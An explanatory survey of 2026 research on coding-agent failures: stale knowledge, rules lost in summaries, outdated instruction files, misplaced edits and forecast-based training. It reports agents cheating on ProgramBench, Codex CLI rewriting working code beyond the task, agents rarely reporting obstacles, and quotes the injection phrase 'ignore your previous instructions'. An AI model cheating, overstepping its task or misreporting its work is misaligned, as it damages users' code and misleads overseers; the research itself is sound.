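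Coding agents can also run the program and look things up. *Update from Hell* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 203 real library upgrades that broke existing code. In one, version 10 of the JavaScript library glob replaced the call `glob.sync` with a separately imported function, `globSync`. The agents could read the library's documentation and had an hour for each task. The best combination of model and harness, GPT-5.5 in GitHub's Copilot CLI, completed 49.3% of the upgrades. The same model completed 34.5% in Claude Code, so the success rate also depends on the harness.

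Outdated knowledge can't explain all of these failures, because the agents often updated some of the affected files and missed others. Some of the new versions may also have been in the models' training data. Instructions to consult the migration guide, update code throughout the repository and test the result raised the pass rates of the two best combinations by a relative 15.0% and 6.1%, or roughly 15 and 6 more tasks.

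A compiler can catch some outdated beliefs without information about the model's training data. *Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev et al., 2026) runs the Rust compiler while the model is still writing, using placeholders for the unfinished parts of the program. One of its two test tasks uses recently updated libraries. Across seven models, the early feedback reduced compiler errors and produced more working code in most cases, compared with compiling only the finished file. This helps when a function's name or inputs have changed, but not when the function now returns cents instead of euros as the same type of number, because the old code still compiles.

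### Facts lost in summaries

A fact can also drop out of the context while it is still true. When a session grows too long, most harnesses have the model summarize it and then continue from the summary. *You don't need long context* (2026) uses a simple example to show why this must lose information. If an agent records a growing series of coin tosses and its summaries have a fixed maximum length, it will eventually lose the results of some tosses. Later summaries are also based on earlier ones, so they can't restore what those left out.

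*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) measured how many rules were lost from an agent's summaries on ProgramBench, where the agent has to rebuild an existing program. The opening message sets three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.93 and the thirtieth omitted 2.65, even though the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries omitted 2.73 rules on average and Claude Opus 4.6's omitted 0.51.

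Benchmark scores barely reflect this. Whether the harness summarized at 160,000 or 380,000 tokens made no measurable difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. An agent can reread its code from disk, but it couldn't reread the rules that way because they were only in the opening message. Losing the rules doesn't explain why agents cheated in these runs, since the cheating began before the first summary.

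Salle and colleagues found a similar pattern in 44 real sessions from SWE-chat. The next summary dropped 6.2% of the user's feature requirements, 35.9% of the instructions about how to work, and 36.8% of the instructions about what to leave alone. An agent that loses an instruction about what to leave alone may edit a file the user had put off limits, with nothing in its context to indicate a problem.

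In a test described in *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026), a coding agent saw ten invented facts, such as a rollback deadline, only once, in a file the experimenters then deleted. Of the later summaries, 106 contained none of the facts. Two contained all ten, after one of the agent's searches happened to bring them back into the context, but the facts were gone again one summary later.

Developers can protect important rules from being lost in a summary by keeping them in a file that the harness reloads. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code reloads the main CLAUDE.md file after each summary, along with up to five files that the agent recently read or edited. Rules that apply only to certain folders disappear from the agent's context until it next opens a matching file. Moving these rules to the main file avoids that gap, but somebody then has to keep the file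 accurate.

### Checking before acting

The simplest safeguard against a stale reading is to reread the file just before editing it. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a harness that records when the agent read each file and rejects an edit if the file has changed since. This check takes little compute, whereas rereading unchanged files fills the context with duplicate text. To avoid this duplication, *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) includes a rule that agents should fetch text again only after a confirmed edit, an external change or a truncated result, or when they need lines they haven't read. An agent can't follow this rule reliably unless the harness notifies it of external changes.

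Checking only the target file would still let an agent edit `invoice.py` on the basis of an old reading of `tax.py`. STORM, a system by Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, gives each file a version number v and accepts a write only if

v_observed(g) = v_current(g) for every file g the agent has read

When an agent's write fails this check, the agent receives the current content of the target file and a list of the other files that have changed. On Commit0-Lite, a benchmark of 16 Python libraries to implement, four Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents sharing a workspace under STORM passed 82.5% of tests, averaged over the libraries. Agents working in separate copies and merging later passed 63.8%, and a single agent passed 66.4%. STORM cost about twice as much per point as the single agent. With two other models, it beat separate copies but did slightly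 worse than a single agent by the same measure. Agents under STORM could also see one another's latest work and left comments explaining their code, so the version check may not account for all of the improvement.

Version checks raise false alarms because even harmless changes advance the version number. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured this for infrastructure operations in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*. For example, an agent might see that a data snapshot has passed validation and decide to put it into use. A new audit entry or a later validation failure would each advance the snapshot's version, but only the validation failure would make the action unsafe.

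| Condition for allowing the write | Harmless changes that blocked it | Operations completed safely |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing in the system has changed | 100% | 29.0% |
| The record's version is the same | 80% | 38.1% |
| The stated safety conditions still hold | 0% | 74.4% |

All three checks prevented every unsafe write in the scenarios covered by the stated conditions. The 80% figure depends on the researchers' mix of changes, since a version check blocks a write after any change to the record and ignores changes elsewhere. Checking the safety conditions directly avoided the version check's false alarms but let through all five hazards that the conditions didn't cover. Listing in advance everything that would make a code edit unsafe is much harder, so a version check may be more practical for code despite the extra retries.

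The harness, the software around the model, should keep the version number. When the small models in this experiment had to copy the number into their requests, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, because a model sometimes wrote a wrong number that happened to match the new version. No unsafe writes occurred when the harness supplied the number.

Saved notes need similar care. *Measure Before You Manage* (2026) describes a run in which an agent reread an unchanged file and the harness gave the file a new version number, which invalidated five records that depended on it. Comparing content hashes would have prevented this. Peng and colleagues' experiment showed that deleting doubtful notes isn't enough. When a note becomes invalid, the agent should check the fact again. How much it has to recheck depends on how finely the system tracks changes. In the EA-Graph codebases, finer tracking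 would mean rechecking about 17 behaviours instead of 88.

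## Project instructions that no longer match the code

Like saved notes, instruction files go out of date. Suppose a team writes "Use print() for progress messages" in CLAUDE.md when all its code does that. The line is both an instruction to the agent and a description of the code at the time. A year later, the team has moved every module to Python's logging library but hasn't updated CLAUDE.md. The line is now wrong as a description, but it is still an instruction to use print().

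In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (October 2026), Xu and Wu separate rules from descriptions. "Run the tests before you commit" is a rule, and no change to the code can make it false. "We use print for progress messages" is a description that an agent can check. "Use print()" is worded as a rule, but like a description, it can go out of date when the code changes.

### How often the files go unmaintained

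Many teams write these files once and leave them. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) traced the files that companies had committed to configure AI tools and found that 73.8% never changed after the first commit. The study covered only about 14 months, so some of the files were still new when it ended. In open-source projects, Ghimire and Damian found that developers had never edited 38% of the instruction files.

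An instruction file can go unedited and still be accurate. Gholinejad (2026), in *Superintelligent Software Engineering*, examined 367 instruction files from GitHub's most popular repositories. The median file hadn't been edited in its repository's last 229 commits. Of the files that included paths, 71% had at least one that didn't exist in the repository. But files that had gone unedited for more commits didn't have more missing paths, and many of the missing paths weren't mistakes. Some were examples, and others were files that the build creates.

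Ghimire and Damian checked a sample of missing paths by hand and estimate that only about 2.2% of the paths in instruction files are wrong. When code moved, developers corrected or removed 61% of the affected lines, usually in the same commit. The other 39% had been wrong for a median of 59 days when the study ended. In *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, Treude and Baltes (2026) looked for references to functions, files and other code elements that had disappeared since the instruction file first appeared. Their tool flagged at least one such reference in 23.0% of 356 repositories, but only 1.27% of all the references it checked. They inspected 50 of the flags and found that 32 were clearly genuine.

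Most lines that name a path or a function are therefore correct. These studies can't show how often a coding convention goes out of date, because they search for names that no longer exist. The old print() line would pass all these checks, since Python still has a print function.

Project instructions go out of date even in active projects. After Supabase, a database company, moved its dashboard to version 19 of the React library, one of its instruction files for agents listed the version as React 18 for 13 days. *Codified Context* (2026), a field report from one complex codebase, describes at least two occasions when outdated documents led agents to write code that conflicted with recent restructuring.

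### Forty projects with outdated files

Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and the existing code consistently used another. They asked the agent to add a feature that required four or five choices between such conventions, but the request didn't mention conventions. There were 16 kinds of choice, such as whether to use print or logging. For each kind, the instruction file specified one option in some projects and the opposite option in others, so a model's own preference for logging, for example, couldn't explain the overall result.

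The agents were Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol. Each agent worked on each project twice under ordinary conditions and twice with an extra sentence in the user's own instruction file, for a total of 320 runs. The sentence told the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" if the documentation and the code disagreed, and to list the inconsistencies in its final reply.

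| | Claude Code | Claude Code, with sentence | Codex CLI | Codex CLI, with sentence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choices that matched the code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported a conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Runs that passed all tests | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 63 of 80 | 80 of 80 |

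Without the sentence, the agents followed the stale file in 649 of 720 choices, or 90.1%. Claude Code nearly always noticed the conflict. In the 79 runs where it reported one, 86.2% of its choices still matched the file. In one reply, it listed the existing modules that used logging and other conventions and said that these "go against CLAUDE.md". Claude Code knew what the code did, so its error was about which source was out of date. If that error was a wrong belief and not a poor choice, it was a wrong belief about a constraint.

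Codex CLI rarely mentioned the conflict, and in a quarter of its runs it changed working code to match AGENTS.md. These 20 runs removed a median of 198 lines from nine existing files. In one project, the agent replaced a type called Column with plain text constants, as AGENTS.md specified, so the original tests could no longer import Column. Xu and Wu restored the original tests after every run so that an agent couldn't pass by editing them. The tests failed in 17 of the 20 rewrites and in no other run.

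Mohammadi and colleagues had seen the same preference a few months earlier. In all 39 trials where a written standard contradicted the existing code, the agents followed the standard, even when it required worse code. For example, the existing code counted money in whole cents, but the agents followed a standard that required dividing it into floating-point numbers, which can introduce rounding errors.

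The researchers then measured how often agents chose the better of two practices when the code already used it. The agents chose it 100% of the time with a correct standard, 33% with no standard, and 0% with an outdated one. Deleting an outdated standard is therefore better than keeping it, but agents don't reliably pick up a convention from the code alone.

### Why agents favour the file

Xu and Wu attribute the result to how the two sources reach the model. Claude Code places CLAUDE.md in a user message ahead of the task, with a preamble stating that the instructions "OVERRIDE any default behavior". Codex CLI delivers AGENTS.md in the same kind of message, labelled as instructions but without that preamble. The existing code arrives later, as tool output, when the agent opens a file.

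Developers train models to give tool output less authority than instructions to defend against prompt injection, an attack in which somebody hides text such as "ignore your previous instructions" in a web page or file that the agent will read. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, assigns an authority level to each instruction and gives tool output no authority of its own. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, trained GPT-5-Mini to resolve conflicts according to such a ranking, and its average score on 16 tests of this rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The same training could lead a model to favour an outdated line in AGENTS.md over the code the line used to describe.

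*Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that models give project files high priority in practice. The experiment gave nine older models pairs of conflicting rules and varied where each rule appeared. Project files tied with system prompts and the user's instructions, and ranked above the descriptions that tell an agent how to use its tools and skills. The experiment didn't test instructions against code that an agent had read, which reaches the agent as a tool's output rather than in its description.

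The one-sentence instruction to follow the code tests more directly whether agents followed the outdated file because they rank instructions above tool output. If they do, the new instruction should make them follow the code. It raised the share of choices that matched the code from 4.2% to 91.4%, even though the outdated file kept its wording and its place in the context. The agents could evidently find the convention in the code and follow it, so a lack of information doesn't explain why they had followed the file.

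Such a direct order would probably work under other explanations too. An agent might assume that a written convention shows what the team wants and that the existing code predates it. The order would correct that assumption even if the agent ignored how each text had arrived. A better test would keep the convention's wording and change only how it reaches the agent, for example by putting it in an ordinary document that the agent opens with a tool. If the ranking is responsible, the agent should then follow the convention much less often. Xu and Wu didn't try this, and Mohammadi and colleagues don't establish the cause either.

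A strict ranking also can't account for all of Xu and Wu's results. Claude Code followed the file in fewer than half of its choices about how to store money and how to handle configuration, although those rules arrived in the same message as the others, so a rule's content must matter too. The ranking is still a plausible part of the explanation, and the remedy works whether or not the ranking is the only cause.

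### Conventions the code hasn't adopted yet

A file and the code can also disagree because the file is newer. A team that has decided to replace print() with logging may write the new rule first and convert the old modules over the following months. An agent that obeyed Xu and Wu's sentence would then add more of the print() calls the team is trying to remove. Xu and Wu's experiment can't show how much harm this would do, because the file was outdated in all 40 projects.

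The code already violated almost a fifth of the dependency rules Ghimire and Damian studied when the rules were written. In 26 of these 33 cases, all the offending imports were older than the project's first instruction file. Several of the rules describe a move away from a library. One project banned imports of the interface library MUI, explaining that "we are actively removing it", and the number of offending imports later fell from 132 to 74. Another banned a standard data-format library from its business code. That code imported the library 107 times when the rule appeared and still did at the end of the study.

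The two situations can look identical to an agent, since in both the file specifies one thing and the code does another. The agent may be able to tell them apart from the project's history. If the code changed after somebody wrote the instruction, the instruction is probably out of date. If the instruction is newer than the code that breaks it, it more likely describes a goal. A harness could look up both dates and give them to the agent, though neither study tested this. The dates could also be misleading, for example if developers have kept adding code that breaks a rule the team still wants.

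Ghimire and Damian suggest that teams add the target, the current exceptions and the direction of change to the file. For example, a team could write, "New code uses logging. Older modules still use print() and will change later." This explains what the agent should write and why most of the code looks different, without giving it a reason to convert the old modules while adding an unrelated feature.

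Whether a team should adopt Xu and Wu's sentence depends on whether its instruction file or its code is usually out of date. The sentence suits a project that rarely updates its instruction file, but it could hinder one in the middle of a migration. The request to list inconsistencies is useful in both cases, because a developer who sees the list can tell which source is wrong. That request would help most with Codex CLI, which reported almost no inconsistencies without it.

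### Outdated commands, procedures and locations

In these experiments the agent could follow an outdated convention without anything going wrong at that moment. An outdated path is different, because the agent finds nothing there. Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, a November 2026 study, took three real examples from open-source projects:

- **Command:** the file of pyflow, a tool for analysing Python code, gave the command `pytest tests/ifds` for running a group of tests. The tests had moved to another folder.
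- **Procedure:** the file of aghub, a Rust project, listed the steps for adding a component and named a folder that had since moved.
- **Location:** the file of cog, a tool for packaging machine-learning models, named the source file for an interface that now lived elsewhere.

The researchers planted 22 small bugs in these projects and asked Claude Code, running either Claude Haiku 5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5.5, to fix them. They left the outdated line in place, corrected it or deleted it, and kept everything else the same. They did 732 runs.

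| Runs that used the old path | Line left stale | Line corrected | Line deleted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Command | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Procedure | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Location | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

The differences depended mainly on whether the agent needed what the line described. An agent normally runs the tests before it finishes a bug fix, so it nearly always ran the documented command. The procedure mattered most when the bug report was vague. The models went to the old folder in 39 of 40 runs when the report said only that something was wrong with the agent descriptors, a part of aghub, and in 16 of 40 when it named the faulty function. None of the location tasks required the file that had moved, and the agents found the right code within two calls. These agents didn't visit an outdated location when they had no need to, but that doesn't show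 that outdated locations are harmless.

The agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, whatever the condition of the line. The clearest effect was extra work. Sonnet made 7.8 tool calls per run with the outdated test command, compared with 5.8 with the correct one. This difference is tentative because it isn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Haiku's runs varied too much to show any effect.

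More worryingly, the old command could appear to work. The test program found no tests and exited with an error, but the agents had usually piped its output into `tail`, which shows only the last few lines. A shell normally reports the status of the last command in such a chain, and `tail` had succeeded. In 64 of the 80 runs, at least one call on the old path ran no tests, and Claude Code didn't flag any of these calls as an error. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, the first check of the finished fix ran no tests. The output usually still included a message that no tests had run, and the agents generally recovered within a few calls.

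Agents used an old path in 133 runs but mentioned the mismatch in the final reply in only 21 of them. No agent in those runs recommended correcting the line that gave the old path, and none edited an instruction file in any of the 732 runs. Leaving the file alone was defensible because the task was to fix a bug, but the next session would start with the same false line.

Sonnet 5.5 reported conflicts in 79 of 80 runs for Xu and Wu, but here it mentioned the problem in only 17 of the 71 runs in which it used an old path. This is possibly because a conflict over conventions is still visible in the code the agent hands over, while a missing folder stops mattering once the agent has found the right one. The timing of the bad test command fits this guess. When the bug report named the function, Sonnet usually hit the problem while checking its fix, and it reported the command in 17 of 20 runs.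 In the 20 runs where it hit the problem earlier, while reproducing the bug, it never reported the command.

Xu and Wu's sentence probably wouldn't prevent any of this, because it deals with coding conventions and the old test folder no longer exists. Correcting the outdated line is better than deleting it. When the line was deleted, most agents avoided the old path, but Sonnet again needed 7.8 calls because it had to work out how to run the tests. In the procedure case, some agents still guessed the old folder from the layout of the code.

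A script can find many of these lines by checking whether each path exists, but it will also raise many false alarms. In Ghimire and Damian's sample, only 42% of the missing paths in instruction files were real errors. Among paths that had existed when somebody wrote the line and had since disappeared, 30 of 32 were real errors. A script that also checks the project's history would therefore waste far less of a maintainer's time, although it would miss paths that were wrong from the beginning.

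### When an instruction file helps

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a team should have an instruction file at all. It ran four combinations of model and harness on 300 established SWE-bench tasks and 138 new ones from 12 less familiar Python repositories whose developers had written instruction files. Each agent worked with no file and with a file generated by a language model. On the new tasks, it also worked with the developers' own file.

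Generated files lowered the success rate by an average of 0.5 percentage points on the established tasks and 2 points on the new ones. Developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. Neither kind of file differed significantly from having no file, but the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. Generated files also raised the cost of a task by 20% to 23%, and developers' files raised it by up to 19%. The agents ran more tests and read more files when they had instructions.

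Agents used the tools that the files mentioned, so the weak results didn't come from agents ignoring the files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task on average when the file mentioned it and almost never when it didn't. They used repository-specific tools 2.5 times per task when the file mentioned them and less than 0.05 times when it didn't. Overviews of the codebase were much less useful. Agents with an instruction file took about as many steps to reach a relevant source file as agents without one, and GPT-5.1 mini took more.

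Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that a file should contain what an agent can't already get from the repository, such as an unusual tool or a local convention. The stale-file experiments support this. Sonnet made about two fewer calls with a correct test command than with none. In the experiment by Mohammadi and colleagues, a correct standard raised the share of better choices from 33% to 100%. An agent can usually rediscover the folder layout by listing the folders.

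Success in this evaluation meant passing tests, which seldom check whether new code uses logging or respects the project's architecture. A file could help with those things and show no benefit here. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues offer weak evidence of such a benefit. In a set of open-source projects where an agent was the first AI coding tool, code complexity rose by 27% after adoption if the project had committed AI configuration and by 53% if it hadn't. Careful teams may be more likely to write such files, so the files may not have caused the difference.

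Leaving out the overview also gives the team less to maintain. About 63% of the paths in the instruction files Ghimire and Damian studied appear under headings about structure or architecture. Those paths go out of date only about half as fast as the rest, but the team still has to correct them when the code moves. In this evaluation, they didn't help agents find the right code faster.

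## Wrong predictions of what an action will do

An agent can know what a file contains and still be wrong about what its next edit will do. In terms of the earlier equations, it has the state s_t right and the transition T wrong. An agent that has read all of `tax.py` in the billing program knows that the code returns euros, but it has to predict whether the program will still charge customers correctly after a switch to cents. Some wrong predictions come from incomplete dependency maps. Others have simpler causes, such as an edit applied to the wrong line or a command with an option that doesn't exist.

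### Silent failures

The damage from a wrong prediction depends largely on whether the agent finds out. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) compares what an action did with what it was supposed to do. In a success, the two match. In a clean failure, the harness refuses the action or the action has no effect, and the agent gets an error it can respond to. In a silent failure, the action has the wrong effect and no error appears.

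If an edit fails with an error, the agent learns that the edit didn't apply and corrects its process model. After a silent failure, the agent not only keeps its wrong prediction but also believes the change is in place, and plans its next steps around that change.

Silent failures are hard to count in ordinary logs because nothing marks them. Althoubi therefore constructed the correct result of each action before running anything, and counted any different result that raised no error as a silent failure.

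### Edits that land in the wrong place

When a language model asks the harness to edit a file, it has to identify the place to change, and edit formats do this in different ways. Suppose an agent reads this file:

```
1  def total(price):
2      price = price - 5      # voucher
3      price = price * 1.20   # tax
4      return price
```

The tax rate has risen to 25%, so the agent asks the harness to replace line 3 with `price = price * 1.25   # tax`. In the meantime, a colleague has added a comment at the top of the file, which moves every line down by one. Line 3 is now the voucher line. After the edit, the file looks like this:

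```
1  # Prices are in euros.
2  def total(price):
3      price = price * 1.25   # tax
4      price = price * 1.20   # tax
5      return price
```

The program runs without an error, but it ignores the voucher and charges tax twice. An item priced at 100 euros now costs 150 euros instead of 118.75.

With search-and-replace, the agent quotes the old tax line and supplies the new one. The harness finds the quoted text on line 4 and changes the right line. If the colleague had re-indented the function, an exact search would have found nothing and returned an error, and the agent could have reread the file.

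Althoubi tested this on 640 edits to 224 Python files by changing each file's indentation or shifting its lines after the agent would have read it but before the edit arrived.

| How the edit identifies its target | Applied correctly after the file changed | Applied wrongly with no error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |
| Exact quoted text | 17.6% | 0% |
| Quoted text, ignoring differences in spacing | 57.1% | 0% |
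| Closest match to the quoted text | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Unified diff (changed lines with their neighbours) | 37.5% to 53.6% | 0% |

The line-number result is for a shift of a single line. Exact search-and-replace never silently misapplied an edit, but it rejected more than four in five edits. Changed indentation presumably caused most of these rejections, since adding a line elsewhere leaves the quoted text intact. Replacing a whole function by name changed the wrong function in 12.7% of cases even when the file hadn't changed, because some files contain several functions with the same name.

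When edits had several parts, the rate of silent failures from accepting the closest match rose from 2.3% to 39.3%, because each part contains less quoted text to match. Accepting the closest match therefore seems a good compromise only for single-part edits.

The harness also needs a rule for quoted text that occurs more than once. The 0% for exact matching depends on the harness refusing such edits. When Althoubi let it take the first match instead, 2.0% of edits went wrong silently. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) tested a first-match rule on edits whose correct result was known in advance. The rule changed the wrong copy in 11 of 97 cases (11%), although nobody had altered the files.

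Even a unique match can put the edit in the wrong place. Suppose two functions contain the same line that calculates tax, and a colleague rewrites that line in the function the agent means to change. The text the agent quotes now appears only in the other function, so the edit would go there.

### What harnesses do when the text doesn't match

*Inside the Scaffold* (2026), which compared the source code of 13 coding agents, found that five had exact-replacement editing tools, built independently by different teams. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a stricter version. The agent must have read the whole file during the session before it can edit, and it gets an error if the text it quotes for replacement is missing or ambiguous.

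Refused edits waste time and money. *CODESTRUCT* (2026) gives agents a tool that edits named parts of a program, such as a function or an import. When GPT-5-mini had to use exact text replacement instead, its success rate fell by only 1.4 percentage points, but its costs rose by 38.7% because it retried edits with mismatched spacing or malformed code.

Many harnesses therefore try looser matches when the exact one fails. Gemini CLI tries progressively looser searches and can use a language model to repair the edit, according to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding agents. The harness in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* matches in nine steps. One of them looks for a block with the right first and last lines and, if there are several candidates, accepts one whose middle is as little as 30% similar to the quoted text. Mistral Vibe has dropped approximate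 matching and now requires an exact, unique match.

Althoubi proposes a middle course called Robust-Apply, which accepts an approximate match only if its similarity is at least 90% and the next-best match scores at least 20 points lower. It made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but on single edits to changed files it applied 51% correctly, compared with 98% for the closest-match rule. A team with good tests might reasonably prefer the closest-match rule, because the tests will catch some of the errors. An agent that works unattended on poorly tested code is better off with a rule that refuses uncertain matches.

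The changes to the files in this benchmark were artificial, so the percentages describe the formats, not how often agents misplace edits in practice. The same failure can happen outside the benchmark, though, because a line number contains no information about what should be on the line, which leaves the harness nothing to check against the file.

### Checking a command before it runs

Althoubi built a similar check for shell commands. It has three parts:

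1. The shell's own parser checks the syntax without executing the command.
2. A lookup checks that the program is installed.
3. A comparison with the program's help text checks that each option exists.

The benchmark contains 9,930 commands for 482 tools. Of these commands, 1,986 are valid and the rest each have one of four types of planted error. The checker caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. All the false alarms came from the third part, because the checker had failed to extract some real options from the help text. The first two parts alone caught half of the errors. Althoubi therefore suggests that a harness should block a command that fails either of the first two parts but only warn about an unrecognized option.

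False alarms would be a bigger problem in practice than on the benchmark, where four fifths of the commands are invalid. A capable agent makes far fewer mistakes. If 20 of every 1,000 commands were invalid, the checker would catch about 19 of them but also flag 98 of the 980 valid ones, so about five out of six warnings would be wrong. Ignoring one ambiguous kind of option cuts the false alarm rate to 7.0%. This doesn't reduce detection on the benchmark, but only because none of the planted errors involve that kind of option.

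Many of the errors would also have been reported without a check, since a shell reports a missing program and most tools reject an option they don't recognize. Checking a command first helps most when it is part of a longer script, because an error halfway through leaves the effects of the earlier commands in place.

The checker can't detect when a valid command is the wrong one, because it has access to the command's text and the installed tools but not to the agent's goal. A well-formed command that deletes the wrong database passes all three parts. So does an edit that is made where the agent intended but introduces a logic error.

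### Learning what code does when it runs

These checks would also let through the switch to cents in `tax.py`. To foresee the wrong charges, an agent has to predict how the program will behave.

Code World Model (*CWM*, 2025), by Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team, was an early attempt to teach this directly. The team noted that models usually learn code as text, line by line, and seldom train on what it does when it runs. They recorded more than 120 million Python functions as they ran and trained a 32-billion-parameter model to predict the local variables after each line. The model also trained on 3 million agent sessions, predicting both the agent's actions and the environment's responses. On CruxEval, a standard benchmark, it correctly predicted the outputs of short Python functions 94.3% of the time.

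In the last stage of its training, reinforcement learning, the rewards depended on solving the task. Ge and colleagues point out that this stage neither checked nor rewarded the model's predictions. Their own system, ANTE (October 2026), does both. Each step goes like this:

1. The agent reasons in ordinary text and writes a one-sentence summary of what it has established and what is still broken.
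2. It forecasts the result of its next action. The forecast has two parts: whether a test will pass, fail or give no verdict, and whether the command will exit cleanly.
3. It decides whether to trust the forecast. An agent that withholds trust still makes the forecast and still acts, but it doesn't commit to being right.
4. It makes one tool call, and the harness executes it.
5. A fixed program reads the actual result from the output and compares it with the forecast.

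Ge and colleagues illustrate the idea with a project in which one of 242 tests fails because of a date-parsing bug. The failing test points to the function `parse()`. An ordinary agent changes the function's output, sees the target test pass and submits the fix, which breaks a neighbouring test. An agent with a written memory of its earlier steps does the same, because the memory contains nothing about what the edit will do. The ANTE agent notes that `parse()` has three callers. It forecasts that changing the output would fix the target test but break the callers, and that adding a default value would let all 242 tests pass. It adds the default value, and the full test suite passes.

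ANTE scores narrower forecasts than the one in the example. An edit produces no test result, so the instructions require the agent to enter "NA" for the test whenever it edits a file. At that step, ANTE scores only the agent's prediction of whether the edit command will run. The agent predicts a test result when it runs the test, after it has edited the file. A prediction such as "this will break the callers" can appear only in the agent's unscored reasoning or summary.

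On a task from the web framework Django, an agent without scored forecasts wrote a patch that passed every target test but broke authentication for projects with custom user models. The agent had tried to run the authentication tests, but they failed to start, first because of a missing module and then because of the test settings. It relied on its own script instead and submitted the patch. Fourteen other episodes in the same run ended the same way. Ge and colleagues suggest that checking forecasts at every test could expose such damage earlier, but that would require the relevant test to run, which it didn't here.

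### When an agent should trust its forecast

If ANTE rewarded only accurate forecasts, the agent would have a reason to guess confidently when it didn't know. The trust decision has its own reward to prevent this. When a test gives a clear result, a trusted forecast earns +α if it is correct and the command exits cleanly, and −γ if it is wrong. The penalty depends on a target accuracy q:

γ = αq / (1 − q)

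Let p be the chance that the forecast is right. The expected reward for trusting it is

pα − (1 − p)γ

which is positive only when p is greater than q. With α = 1 and q = 0.8, the penalty is

γ = 0.8 / 0.2 = 4

One wrong forecast then cancels out four correct ones. An agent that is right 90% of the time averages 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 per trusted forecast. At 80% the average is zero, and at 70% it is 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5.

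If withholding trust were free, an agent with unreliable forecasts could avoid every penalty by never trusting any. ANTE therefore charges a small cost κ each time the agent withholds trust. Trusting is now the better choice when pα − (1 − p)γ is greater than −κ, which means

p > q − κ / (α + γ)

With κ = 0.5 in the same example, the threshold for trusting falls from 80% to 0.8 − 0.5/5 = 70%. Trusting still has a positive expected reward only above 80% accuracy, but between 70% and 80% it loses less than withholding trust. At 75% accuracy, trusting loses 0.25 on average, compared with 0.5 for withholding trust.

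The values in the experiment were much more lenient. With α = 0.05, γ = 0.0625 and κ = 0.02, q is about 56% and the threshold is about 38%, so the agent should trust some forecasts that are more likely to be wrong than right. At the start of reinforcement learning, 44% of its forecasts were correct, so trusting all of them would have been better than trusting none. Since the share of trusted forecasts doubled during training, "trust" in ANTE's output isn't a sign of high confidence.

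### What the gains show

The model first trained by imitating 12,500 successful sessions, with forecasts filled in from what actually happened. It then trained by reinforcement learning, attempting each task eight times and learning from its own results.

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives every step of an attempt the same credit, including the steps that made things worse. In one successful attempt on SymPy, a mathematics library, the agent broke two tests at step 30 and removed the code that broke them at step 41. A single reward for solving the task would reinforce both steps. ANTE adjusts the credit by comparing steps from different attempts where the agent made the same forecast.

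During this stage, the largest model's share of correct forecasts rose from 44% to 69%, counting only steps where a test clearly passed or failed. Part of that rise may have come from better coding, because an agent that fixes more bugs sees more tests pass, so a guess of "pass" is more likely to be right. ANTE's judgements of whether its own attempt had solved the task are stronger evidence that the forecasts contain real information. They were correct 73.2% of the time, compared with 58.4% for a separate model that another team had trained for such judgements and about 57% for always guessing success.

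The next table shows what happened to task success on SWE-bench Verified. All the rows start from Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model.

| Version | Issues resolved |
| --- | --- |
| Before this training | 25.0% |
| Trained without summaries or forecasts | 51.0% |
| Trained with summaries only | 52.4% |
| Trained with forecasts, but no trust rewards or step-by-step credit | 54.2% |
| Full ANTE | 57.2% |

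The same kind of training without forecasting reached 51.0%, which accounts for most of the rise from 25.0% to 57.2%. This matched baseline started from the same model, imitated the same sessions with the same tool calls, and practised on the same set of tasks, so the remaining 6.2 points are a fair estimate of what the whole forecasting package added.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one part of the package. The intermediate versions suggest that roughly half of the gain came from the forecasts and the training on their results, and the other half from the trust rewards and step-by-step credit. Writing forecasts doesn't seem to be enough, since after the imitation stage alone the model resolved 46.4% of issues when it wrote them and 48.8% when it didn't. The model may have learned more about how code behaves from having its forecasts scored, whether or not it consulted them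 when choosing an action. An experimenter could test whether a trained agent relies on its forecasts by replacing them with wrong ones and seeing whether its actions change, as Peng and colleagues did with saved records.

The repeated evaluations also used only one trained copy of each version, so they don't measure how much the gap would vary between training runs. The gain increased with model size, from 2.8 points at 7 billion parameters to 4.4 at 14 billion and 6.2 at 32 billion. All three models are small compared with those in commercial coding agents, and it is unclear whether the trend continues at larger sizes.

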